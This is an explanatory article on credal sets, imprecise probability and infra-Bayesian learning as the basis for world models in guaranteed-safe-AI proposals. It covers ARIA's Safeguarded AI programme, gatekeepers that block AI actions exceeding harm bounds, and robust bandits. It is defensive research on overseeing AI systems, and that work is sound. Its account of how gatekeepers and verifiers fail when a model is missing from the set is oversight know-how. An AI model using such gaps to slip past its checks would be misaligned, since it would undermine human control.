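# Credal sets, imprecise probability and infra-Bayesian world models for provable AI safety

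## Verifiers, world models and sets of probability distributions

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee about the harm they can do. The guarantee is proved for a model of the system's surroundings, so if the model is wrong, the system can be dangerous even when the proof is correct. Some researchers therefore want to replace the single probabilistic model with a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions, and require the guarantee to hold for every distribution in it. The mathematics of such sets, called imprecise probability, is decades older than these safety proposals.

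### The three parts of a safety guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of approaches its name. The paper's seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The first author, David Dalrymple, worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set up a research programme around the idea. The approach requires three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification formally states what must not happen, usually as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier is a procedure that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. One of the paper's examples is a service that synthesises DNA to order. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, its specification rules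 out sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen, and the guarantee would be that the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative bound.

The world model is necessary because whether an output harms anyone depends on what happens after it leaves the machine. Ordinary software verification can establish that a program never returns a certain output for a certain input, but not what effects an output will have.

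Formally, a policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a distribution over next actions. A world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state, which may be a single distribution or a credal set. The specification φ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. This definition does not include the real environment. The specification and the verifier both take m as input, so two worlds that differ only in ways m leaves out will yield the same certificate.

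Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken some formally verified systems by tampering with physical properties of the hardware. A proof about software doesn't cover those properties unless someone has put them in the model. Their paper also gives a formula for how such gaps add up. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand, that lower bound is about 0.90 after 1,000 steps and 0.37 after 10,000. To keep the bound above 0.999 over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about one in a million. The verifier cannot supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from outside the model.

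One objection is that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out elaborate and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker, since the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form nobody can audit.

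In learning theory, realizability is the assumption that the true environment P* is in the set H of hypotheses the learner considers (P* ∈ H). In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio (2024) gives the version from statistical learning, in which some available model has zero expected risk, and asks what a learner should do when the distribution of the data can shift. Realizability can hold for a model of a chessboard, but almost certainly fails for a model of a city full of people if the model must commit to a single probability distribution over everything they might do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could model human behaviour both accurately and intelligibly. They suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours, each of which may itself be random, and having the verifier check the specification against every behaviour in the set.

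### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A set of probability distributions expresses Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty to which one assigns no particular probabilities. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Roulette involves only risk, while predicting how pedestrians will react to a kind of vehicle they have never encountered also involves a good deal of Knightian uncertainty.

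A credal set K can represent both at once. It is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Closed means that K includes its own boundary. Convex means that if p and q belong to K, so does every mixture λp + (1 − λ)q with λ between 0 and 1. Each distribution in K carries ordinary probabilities, while the choice among the distributions carries none. For a quantity f, such as a cost or a reward, the lower and upper expectations are its smallest and largest expected values over the set:

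L(f) = min Eₚ[f], over all p in K

U(f) = max Eₚ[f], over all p in K

When f equals 1 if an event A happens and 0 otherwise, L and U give the lower and upper probabilities of A, and U(A) = 1 − L(not A). If K has one member, L and U are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability. If K contains every distribution, any event that is neither impossible nor certain has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, which represents complete ignorance.

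Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, works through a medical example. Eight people take a cheap blood test that cannot tell group A from group B. One has group AB, two have O, and the other five have A or B. Taking the frequencies as probabilities, group A may have any probability from 0 to 5/8, and group B has the rest of the 5/8. A treatment has effectiveness 0.5 on group A, 0.6 on B, 0.7 on AB and 0.1 on O, so its expected effectiveness lies between 0.425 (if all five are A) and 0.4875 (if all five are B). A second treatment, with effectiveness 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8 on the same groups, has the same two bounds, but its worst case comes when all five are B. In general, an expected value is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum and maximum over a credal set occur at extreme points, the members that are not mixtures of other members.

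Which treatment should a doctor choose? The maximin rule selects the option whose worst expected value over the set is highest. Writing r(a, s) for the reward from option a in state s, it chooses

a* = the option a that maximises min Eₚ[r(a, s)], over all p in K

and here the two treatments tie at 0.425. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* sets this rule beside a more demanding one, under which one option ranks at least as high as another only if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the set. By that standard the treatments have no ranking at all, because the second does better if the five patients are A and the first does better if they are B.

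Tossing a fair coin to choose between the treatments does better than either one alone, giving an expected effectiveness of about 0.456 however the five patients divide between A and B. Randomising can never beat the best fixed option with a single distribution, but it can with a credal set, as Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. Kosoy also remarks that the maximin rule has the structure of a zero-sum game, in which an opponent picks the distribution from K after seeing the choice. The opponent is only a way of expressing caution about the Knightian part of the uncertainty.

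Definitions of a credal set vary slightly. Quaeghebeur requires only that the set be nonempty, and warns that gaps in the set can lead to different choices under some decision rules. Under maximin the gaps make no difference, because adding the missing mixtures and boundary points doesn't change any worst case. Kosoy uses this to justify considering only closed convex sets. However, infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, also includes a more general object called an infradistribution.

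The idea that probabilities may lack exact values goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that no one can put a number on the probability of every argument (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix*). Daniel Ellsberg turned the idea into a problem about choice in 1961. In Kosoy's version, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bet pays 100 dollars if a ball of a named colour comes out. People usually value the two bets on the second urn equally, and below either bet on the first, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments that found this pattern less often than people had assumed. No single distribution can produce the pattern, because the values of the red and black bets on each urn must add up to 100 dollars. If the probability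 of red in the second urn may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the maximin rule values each bet on it at 40 dollars, against 50 for the first urn. The philosopher Isaac Levi supplied the term "credal set" for such a set of probabilities and argued that these sets should be convex. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) became an influential treatment of the subject.

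In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for the maximin rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Classical expected-utility theory assumes independence: if someone prefers f to g, mixing both with the same third option h leaves the preference unchanged. Preferring the coin toss between the treatments violates this assumption, because the toss mixes two equally ranked options and is ranked above both. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only when h gives the same result whatever happens, since such an option can't serve as a hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which mixing two equally ranked options never produces a worse one. Together with the usual conditions, such as transitivity and continuity, these axioms hold exactly when a person ranks options by their worst expected utility over some closed convex set of distributions. Unless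 the person is indifferent between all options, their preferences determine the set uniquely. This set describes how the person is disposed to choose, and the axioms don't require it to contain the true distribution.

### A gatekeeper with two models

Suppose a gatekeeper, a program that checks an AI system's actions before they are carried out, allows an action only if its probability of harm is at most 0.001. The gatekeeper's designers have two models of the environment. For one proposed action, model M1 gives a harm probability of 0.0001 and model M2 gives 0.02. The designers think M1 is much better supported, so they assign it a weight of 99% and M2 a weight of 1%.

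A gatekeeper that works with a single distribution takes the weighted average,

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000299

or about 0.0003, and the action passes with room to spare. The designers would have to raise the weight on M2 to about 4.5% before the average reached the limit.

A gatekeeper that uses a credal set considers all mixtures of M1 and M2. A mixture with weight λ on M2 has a harm probability of 0.0001 + 0.0199λ, which is largest when λ = 1. The upper probability of harm is 0.02, twenty times the limit, so the action fails the test. This test is the maximin rule in another form. If blocking the action is worth 0, and passing it is worth 0.001 without harm and 0.001 − 1 with harm, then the expected value of passing is 0.001 minus the probability of harm. The lowest expected value over the set is at least zero exactly when the upper probability of harm is within the limit.

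The average of 0.0003 comes from one of those mixtures, the one with λ = 0.01. Both gatekeepers use the same two models, but they differ in whether they give the designers' 1% any weight. Keeping the set and assigning probabilities to its members does not provide a middle option. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, using those probabilities to average the members gives a single distribution again, and therefore the first gatekeeper's verdict.

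Suppose now that there is a third model, M3, which nobody wrote down, and that it gives the action a harm probability of 0.3.

| Basis for the decision | Probability of harm | Result at a limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 alone | 0.0001 | Passes |
| M2 alone | 0.02 | Fails |
| Average with 1% on M2 | about 0.0003 | Passes |
| Worst case over all mixtures of M1 and M2 | 0.02 | Fails |
| M3, in neither calculation | 0.3 | Would fail |

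M3 has no weight in the average, and no mixture of M1 and M2 gives a harm probability near 0.3. If M3 is the true description, realizability fails for the first gatekeeper and the second gatekeeper's set does not contain the truth. The second gatekeeper still blocks this action, but only because M2 lies at the edge of its set. If M1 and M2 both give another action a harm probability of 0.0001 and M3 again gives 0.3, both gatekeepers allow it, and each can produce a valid proof that it was right to do so.

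A credal set thus removes one source of error, the weight on M2, but not another, the list of models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general difficulty, which is that evidence too thin to single out one distribution may also be too thin to single out one set. Admitting every distribution would bring in M3 and any other overlooked model, but the upper probability of harm would then be 1 for every action that could conceivably do harm, and the gatekeeper would block them all. A useful set therefore has to exclude some distributions, and someone has to decide which. This leaves open whether requiring a safety bound to hold across such a set makes the guarantee less vulnerable to errors in the model or moves those errors into the choice of the set.

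## The case for proving safety over a whole class of models

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out the plan for the ARIA research programme of the same name. The plan's central requirement is that a safety guarantee should hold across a whole family of possible circumstances, with no probabilities assigned to its members. The case for this rests partly on the limits of testing and partly on the fact that adding models to the family never weakens a worst-case bound.

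### From test questions to a universal condition

Developers mostly check an AI model before release in one of two ways, and Dalrymple argues that neither can support a guarantee. In an evaluation, they ask the model a finite list of questions, estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and release it if the rate is no higher than a chosen threshold. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke unsafe answers, and the developers release the model if the attempts fail. Either method can reveal a problem, but if neither does, the developers still know little about how the model will respond to other prompts or behave inside larger programs that call it repeatedly. If 10,000 test prompts produce no unsafe answer, the usual 95% confidence bound on the unsafe rate is about 3 in 10,000. That bound applies to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, not to prompts chosen by someone looking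 for a weakness.

Dalrymple would prefer to deploy a system only if

P(unsafe trajectory when the AI system operates in C) ≤ p, for every C in I

where I is an infinite family of plausible initial conditions in the place where the system will operate, and a trajectory is the course of events that follows. Each C leaves room for chance, so the condition tolerates some risk. But because the members of I carry no weights, a low risk in most conditions can't make up for a high risk in one.

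This is the credal-set test in different notation. Each C gives a distribution over trajectories, and mixing these distributions never raises the worst-case probability of harm, so the system passes exactly when that upper probability is at most p.

To enforce the condition, Dalrymple proposes adapting existing AI models, some to help people write the world model and the specification, and others to search for a proof. A training process would adjust the autonomous system until a proof could be found. A small, formally verified program would check the proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI system that found it. Dalrymple wants human teams to audit every change to the world model because people would still have to trust it.

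The programme's first call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), applies the same requirement to models of the world. ARIA writes that probability alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility". It proposes that a description of a system should define a class of probabilistic models, and that the system is correct if, for every model in the class, the probability of harm from deploying it stays within a limit set by society. ARIA describes credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining probability with nondeterminism, which in computer science means a range of possibilities without probabilities. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theoretical work, but said it was unlikely to fund approaches at odds with probabilistic modelling, so the sets were meant to extend probability theory, not replace it.

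ARIA credits the idea of using classes of models to the computer scientist Jeannette Wing, one of the authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, starts from the standard form of a verification problem,

E, M ⊨ P

which means that a program M has property P when it runs in environment E. For a machine-learned model, Wing replaces E with D, a description of the data the model will meet, including data nobody has seen yet. A conventional proof covers every possible input. A learned model, however, is only meant to work on data that real-world processes produce, so Wing does not want to prove P for every distribution. The proof should cover a specified class. For an image classifier, this might include pictures that someone has rotated or darkened. For a hiring tool, it might include all groups of applicants similar, in some formal sense, to the group in the training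 data.

ARIA's classes contain models of everything a deployed system might affect, which are far harder to specify than the distributions of input data in Wing's classes. Even with input data, Wing saw that the assumptions someone makes about unseen data will tend to be the ones that went into building M, so a mistake could affect both the system and the proof about it. Wing suggests checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a description small enough to check by hand and refining it when verification fails. These methods should work better for photographs, which are easy to collect, than for an epidemic or an economy.

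### Why the class has no weights

In a revised thesis with the same short title, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple argues that assigning a probability to each model in the class instead is not a general solution, mainly because some spaces of possibilities do not come with a probability measure, or even with a standard notion of size from which to define a uniform distribution.

Suppose engineers know only that a type of pump runs for somewhere between 1 and 100 hours between failures. If they treat every number of hours as equally likely, the probability that the figure exceeds 50 is about 51%. If they instead describe the pump by its failure rate, which lies between 0.01 and 1 per hour, and treat every rate as equally likely, the same probability is about 1%. The engineers have the same information in both cases and have only described it differently. A set that contains both distributions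 at least shows that the answer is unsettled. The example is extreme, since engineers usually know something about similar pumps, but a new kind of AI system in a setting with no track record is a comparable case.

A betting problem is sometimes used to make a stronger claim, that no single distribution can represent certain reasonable beliefs. In the problem, a coin is biased by more than five percentage points in an unknown direction. A gambler can bet on heads, on tails, or on a fair twenty-sided die showing 12 or more, which has probability 0.45. Any distribution over the coin's outcome gives heads or tails a probability of at least 0.5, so one of the coin bets always looks better than the die. Yet betting on the die is sensible if someone may have predicted the gambler's choice and rigged the coin against it. The maximin rule selects the die because either coin bet could have a winning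 probability of zero.

This example proves less than it seems to. If the bias doesn't depend on the bet, the gambler can choose a side at random and win half the time. If it does, a probabilistic model can give a separate probability of winning for each bet. These conditional probabilities don't form a single distribution over the coin's outcome, but a world model in guaranteed safe AI already takes the system's action as an input, so it can include them. The case for a set is stronger when nobody can say how the coin responds to bets, or how likely it is to respond at all.

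### Harm compared with doing nothing

A limit on the total probability of harm would be hard to apply in a hospital or on a power grid, where people come to harm whatever the AI system does. Dalrymple's thesis therefore gives an example of a specification that compares two runs of the world model. In slightly simplified notation, it is

P(someone is harmed in W(AI, ω) who is not harmed in W(nothing, ω)) < 10⁻⁴

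The symbol ω stands for all the unknowns and is drawn from a distribution Ω. W(AI, ω) is what happens when the AI controller operates under those unknowns, and W(nothing, ω) is what happens under the same unknowns if the controller does nothing. The specification counts only harm to people who would otherwise have escaped it. Protecting other people does not offset that harm, so a controller that prevents many injuries would still fail if it had a 0.0002 probability of injuring someone who would have been safe without it.

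Because the comparison is made separately for each ω, the total probability of harm in each run does not determine the quantity in the specification. Suppose only one person could be harmed, with probability 0.001 whether or not the controller operates. If the same unknowns lead to harm in both runs, the controller never harms anyone who would have been safe, and the quantity is 0. If different unknowns lead to harm in each run, the quantity is 0.001, ten times the limit. An experiment that switches the controller on and off at random could measure the two totals but not how the harms overlap, because only one of the two runs takes place under a given ω.

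Two world models can therefore give the same value for every measurable frequency and still differ on whether the system passes. More data of the same kind would never show which model is right, and this seems a better reason for using a set than a general appeal to humility. A credal set can include every degree of overlap consistent with the measurements, instead of assuming one as a single distribution must.

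As written, the specification uses only one distribution, Ω. To apply it to a class of models, the verifier has to establish the limit for every distribution in the class. One method in Dalrymple's revised thesis is an adversarial search, in which a program looks for the values of the unweighted unknowns that make the outcome worst. The wider aim is to prove statements of the form

l(θ) ≤ P(B at time t₁, given A at time t₀) ≤ u(θ), for every θ in Θ

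where A might be that a grid is running normally, B that it has failed an hour later, and θ any quantity that the engineers do not want to guess. The bounds l and u may depend on θ, but the proof has to cover all its values.

### Why adding models is safe

Let K be a set of models and K⁺ a larger set that contains it. The highest probability of harm over K⁺ can't be lower than the highest over K:

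max P(harm) over K⁺ ≥ max P(harm) over K

If a system meets its limit for every model in the larger set K⁺, it also meets the limit for every model in K. Checking against K⁺ may reject a safe system, but it can't approve one that breaks the limit on any model in K. For this reason, computer scientists call the method sound. They call K⁺ an over-approximation of K.

Averages don't have this property. Suppose the gatekeeper starts with model M2 alone, which gives a harm probability of 0.02, above the limit of 0.001. The designers then add other models that each give a probability of 0.0001, and weight all the models equally. The average is still just above the limit with 21 additions, but with 22 it falls to about 0.00097 and the action passes, although nobody has found anything wrong with M2. Under the worst-case test, the action fails however many such models the designers add.

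The difference matters because Dalrymple wants AI systems to draft many parts of the world models and humans to check them. If an AI system adds a mistaken model to the set, the test can become too strict but not too lenient. Auditors can therefore concentrate on changes that remove a model or narrow a range, since only these can allow an action that previously failed. With a weighted average, they would have to examine every addition and every weight.

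*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is less restrictive than the ARIA programme. Its definition allows a single world model, a set of them, or a distribution over them, so a system can qualify with a proof about one carefully chosen distribution. But Dalrymple and colleagues also say that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively. In practice, conservative over-approximation favours using a set of models over averaging across them.

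Over-approximation also lets designers replace a complicated model with a simple one. Dalrymple and colleagues call the simple model a sound abstraction if it allows everything the detailed system can do, translated into the simple model's terms. An engineer might replace a full simulation of a battery with the statement that its temperature rises by between 0 and 2 degrees a minute. If the simulation never leaves that range, a proof that the battery stays safe throughout the range also applies to the simulation. The paper's most ambitious suggestion is to use models verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Even these would need something like a credal set, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells as well as on physical laws. Designers could also combine a strict physical model of a sensor with a much looser model of the people around it.

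An overly strict verifier is safe only if something safe happens when it rejects an action or policy. Blocking a DNA order leaves the world roughly as it was, but switching off a car's controller on a motorway does not. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple therefore calls for a backup policy that takes over when verification of the main policy fails. The backup performs less well but has a stronger guarantee over a wider range of situations, and it needs its own proof. If the set of models is so broad that neither policy passes, the soundness of the test does not help choose between them.

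### From a boundary to a scale

A credal set has a sharp boundary, so a distribution just inside it can block an action while one just outside has no effect. A more general way of representing belief gives each distribution a score from zero to infinity for how inconsistent it is with what someone believes. The only condition on the scores is a mild form of continuity, under which a distribution's score can't jump above the scores of those close to it. A credal set is the special case in which its members score zero and all other distributions score infinity.

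An ordinary Bayesian belief, represented by a single distribution q, also fits this scheme. The score of p is its relative entropy from q, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which is zero only when p equals q. Adding scores combines beliefs from different sources. Adding the scores of two credal sets leaves only the distributions that belong to both. Adding an observation to q gives the usual Bayesian result plus a constant, the negative natural logarithm of the probability q gave the observation. For a probability of 0.01, the constant is about 4.6. Ordinary updating discards this constant, though a large value is a sign that the model may be wrong.

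A gatekeeper still needs a rule for turning scores into decisions. Dalrymple's revised thesis refers to minimax weighted expected regret, a rule from Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung. Each distribution gets a weight between 0 and 1, which falls as its inconsistency score rises. An option's regret under a distribution is how much worse it does than the best available option. The rule multiplies each regret by the distribution's weight and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

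For the gatekeeper with models M1 and M2, wrongly passing the action has a regret of 0.019 under M2, and wrongly blocking it has a regret of 0.0009 under M1. With equal weights, the gatekeeper blocks the action. If M1 has weight 1 and M2 has weight 0.01, the weighted regret from passing the action falls to 0.00019, and the gatekeeper passes it. The decision changes when M2's weight drops below about 0.047, which gives the same odds between the models at which a decision based on their average would change. In this simple case, softening the boundary brings back the dependence on weights that the credal set was supposed to remove. It also loses the one-way protection, because a gatekeeper with only M2 would block the action, and adding M1 with a much larger weight reverses that decision.

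The general scheme also requires the modeller to specify a lot. Writing down one distribution over many variables is already hard, and scoring every possible distribution involves far more choices, with less guidance. Probabilistic dependency graphs, which Halpern developed with Oliver Richardson, make the task more manageable. The modeller enters probabilities for small groups of variables, such as the probability of a traffic jam given rain, and states how much confidence each entry deserves. The graph then determines a score for every distribution over all the variables. Combining two graphs adds their scores, as in the general scheme.

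Software could translate graphs, credal sets and ordinary distributions into scores as a common format, so nobody would have to write the scores by hand. But the translation loses information. One modeller might enter the probability of rain and the probability of a jam given rain, while another enters the probability of a jam and the probability of rain given a jam. Both can end up with identical scores. If the rain gauge later turns out to be faulty, the two modellers will need to correct different entries, and the scores don't show which. This is a good reason to keep the graph in a world model that people have to audit.

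### The programme since its change of direction

Dalrymple's original plan had a political purpose as well as a technical one. If researchers could agree that AI with quantitative guarantees was feasible and profitable enough, competing developers might find it in their own interest to use superhuman AI only inside such systems. The plan included training specialised AI models to write world models and find proofs, but ARIA dropped this training in late 2025. In an interview with ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund would probably soon arrive anyway.

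Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, Ammann moves the £18 million intended for machine learning into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient to AI, with its first applications in cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the budget is £59 million, of which £22 million supports eight projects that use AI to produce proofs about widely used software and hardware. Dalrymple remains as a technical adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

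The commitment to sets remains after these changes. Ammann still wants a framework that can hold both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and still gives a limit on harm relative to doing nothing as an example of a specification. But work on the new priorities will mainly test the simplest case, the set of all distributions. A proof that a program behaves correctly on every input covers every distribution over inputs, including those an attacker would choose, so nobody has to decide which distributions to leave out. The hard cases need a smaller set, because a single distribution would assume too much knowledge and the set of all distributions would block every action. Ammann places these cases further off, and lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models among the ways to extend formal methods to more systems. For scientific models of climate or disease, Ammann suggests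 that verification may have to aim to show that a model is consistent rather than correct.

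## The infra-Bayesian case for hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In ARIA's plan, people write the set of models and a verifier checks a policy against it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead wanted to prove things about an agent that learns about its surroundings while acting in them. Such an agent is part of the world it has to model, so it cannot hold an exact model of that world. Their theory, infra-Bayesianism, therefore uses sets of distributions.

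### Why an exact model is out of reach

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis in some class a probability, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that best predict its observations. Its predictions about what happens under its own policy will converge to the truth if the prior gives the true environment any positive probability, but may never do so if that probability is zero.

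*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a coin example to show that the damage varies. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias and that all biases are equally likely. After k heads in n flips, it estimates the probability of heads on the next flip as (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation in the learner's hypothesis class. If the coin instead gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles. After 15 flips the learner has seen five heads and puts the probability of heads at about 0.35, just before a run of 16 heads. After that run its estimate is about 0.67, just before a run of 32 tails.

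The essay's main argument is that an agent cannot use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has, and that the real world contains the agent's own hardware as well as other agents that may be just as capable. If Alice has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot also have a perfect model of Alice, because he would then have a perfect model of himself.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty in game theory. Two players each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H, so if one player adopts it, the other faces an opponent that their hypotheses exclude. Finding a general and natural class that contains a strategy that does well against all its members remains an open problem.

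A reader of the essay objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose a learner must find out which of two functions is labelling networks. One gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell them apart by asking for the label of a fully linked network with n points, which is n under the first function and 1 under the second. Another commenter accepted the example but considered it contrived, arguing that in practice nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right for an agent in the open world, though less so for a controller in a sealed machine.

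The essay also argues against single distributions with a bet in which a very good predictor picks questions that the agent will get wrong. As with the rigged coin in the previous section, an agent with a single distribution can avoid the loss if that distribution links the predictor's choice to the agent's answers. The argument from computation is therefore the stronger reason to use sets.

### Hypotheses with gaps

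In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian framework, a hypothesis fixes some features of the environment and leaves the rest to an imaginary adversary. Formally, it is the set of all distributions that have the fixed features. The hypothesis is true if the environment's behaviour stays inside this set, so realizability no longer requires a hypothesis that matches the environment in every detail.

Consider an endless sequence of bits. Each bit in an odd position is 1 with probability 0.9, whatever came before. The bits in even positions come from something the agent can't model, such as the decisions of another AI system. An ordinary hypothesis has to give every even bit a probability and will almost certainly get some of them wrong. The infra-Bayesian hypothesis contains every distribution P that satisfies

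P(next bit is 1, given the bits so far) = 0.9, at every odd position

and sets no condition at even positions. The even bits can follow any pattern, and can depend on earlier bits or on what the agent has done. The set is convex, because the condition is the same as P(bits so far, then 1) = 0.9 × P(bits so far), and any mixture of distributions that satisfy this equation also satisfies it.

Suppose that before each bit the agent can bet one unit on 0, bet one unit on 1, or pass. Betting on 1 at an odd position has an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At an even position, either bet has a worst case of −1, so an agent following the maximin rule passes. Its expected gain is therefore 0.8 for every two bits, even though it cannot predict the even bits.

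The agent assumes the worst only within a hypothesis. It still holds an ordinary prior over the hypotheses themselves, and ranks policies by

the sum, over all hypotheses h, of prior(h) × the lowest expected reward over the distributions in h

Let hypothesis A be the one above, and let hypothesis B be the same except that each odd bit is 0 with probability 0.9. If the prior gives A 70% and B 30%, a single bet on 1 at an odd position has a value of 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the agent bets. If the agent instead put A and B into one set without weights, the worst case for the same bet would be −0.8, and the agent would decline it. An infra-Bayesian agent is therefore less cautious than a gatekeeper that requires safety under every model, and its choices depend on weights that someone has to supply.

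The weights are hard to read as ordinary probabilities, because infra-Bayesian hypotheses can overlap. For example, "odd bits are usually 1" and "odd bits are usually 1 and even bits are always 0" can both be true. One way to construct the prior is to imagine a prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours simple ones, and replace each description with a manageable set that contains it. The weights then express how much the agent should care about doing well under each hypothesis. If a policy's average shortfall over the prior is at most r, its shortfall under a hypothesis with weight w is at most r/w. For a hypothesis with a weight of 1%, this bound is a hundred times looser than the bound on the average.

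As observations arrive, the agent has to revise both the weights and the sets using infra-Bayesianism's own update rule. But the main theorems about learning don't use the prior, because they bound the learner's shortfall separately for every hypothesis in the class.

### Robust bandits and their benchmark

Those theorems are about robust bandits, which Kosoy first called imprecise bandits. In a bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options and sees what happens. A robust bandit consists of a set X of options, a set D of outcomes, a known reward r(x, y) for each option x and outcome y, and a class H of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h assigns every option x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. At the start, the adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from H without revealing it. Each of the T rounds then has four steps:

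1. The learner picks an option x.
2. The adversary picks a distribution P from h*(x).
3. Chance selects an outcome y according to P, and the learner sees y.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y).

The adversary can respond to everything that has happened so far, including the learner's latest choice. The guaranteed value of an option is its worst expected reward under the true hypothesis:

v(x) = min Eₚ[r(x, y)], over all P in h*(x)

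The best guaranteed value is V* = max v(x), over all x in X, and the learner's regret is

regret = T·V* − the expected total reward over T rounds

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward eventually comes close to V* or exceeds it. If regret grows like √T, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

The bit sequence becomes a robust bandit if each round consists of an odd bit and the even bit after it. The option with the best guarantee is to bet on 1 for the odd bit and pass on the even one, so V* = 0.8 and the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 800. If every even bit is 1, betting on 1 every time would earn 1,800 on average, but a learner that earns 800 still has no regret, because regret is measured against the best guarantee that the true hypothesis offers. That guarantee can be far below what the best action would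 have earned in the actual world.

Researchers often use the more ambitious benchmark of the best fixed choice in hindsight. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) avoid this benchmark because of earlier results on problems in which each round is an episode of many steps. Those results include cases where regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

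The weaker benchmark can become more demanding when several hypotheses in H are true at once. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis will earn, on average, at least roughly the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees. If every even bit is 1 and H also contains that hypothesis, the learner must eventually earn about 1.8 per round. Adding hypotheses to H can therefore raise the reward the learner has to achieve, though it usually also slows learning.

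Suppose the reward is −1 if a round causes harm and 0 otherwise. The benchmark V* is then minus the lowest upper probability of harm among the options. If that probability is 0.001 and regret is √T, the expected number of harmful rounds is at most 0.001T + √T. This comes to 10 + 100 over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 + 1,000 over a million. Averaged over all rounds, the extra harm becomes negligible in the long run, but it can all come early, while the learner is still finding out which options are dangerous. That may be tolerable for minor traffic accidents but not for the release of a pathogen.

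A low-regret learner can also be dangerous if the true hypothesis leaves out features that safety depends on. Suppose no hypothesis in H places any limit on the harmful event. The adversary can then cause harm whatever the learner does, so V* is −1, and a learner that causes harm in every round has zero regret. A regret bound is therefore useful for safety only if the hypotheses constrain those features.

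### Which classes a learner can handle

In an ordinary bandit problem, a statistician can assume that each option has a fixed distribution of rewards. Kosoy uses a city's traffic lights to show how that assumption can fail. Two roads run from a neighbourhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Each day an algorithm sets the timing of the lights at the two crossings. The residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps in response to the lights. Each hypothesis fixes the average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road, but does not specify how the residents divide their trips.

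Methods for adversarial bandits, which let rewards change arbitrarily from round to round, don't solve this problem either. With infinitely many options, they need the reward to depend regularly on the option, but drivers may change their habits abruptly when a light stays red a second longer. In a robust bandit, only the credal sets have to depend on the option in a regular way. In the worst case here, every leisure trip takes whichever road has the longer average wait, so the best the algorithm can do is use the same timings at both crossings. It only has to learn the two averages to choose those timings.

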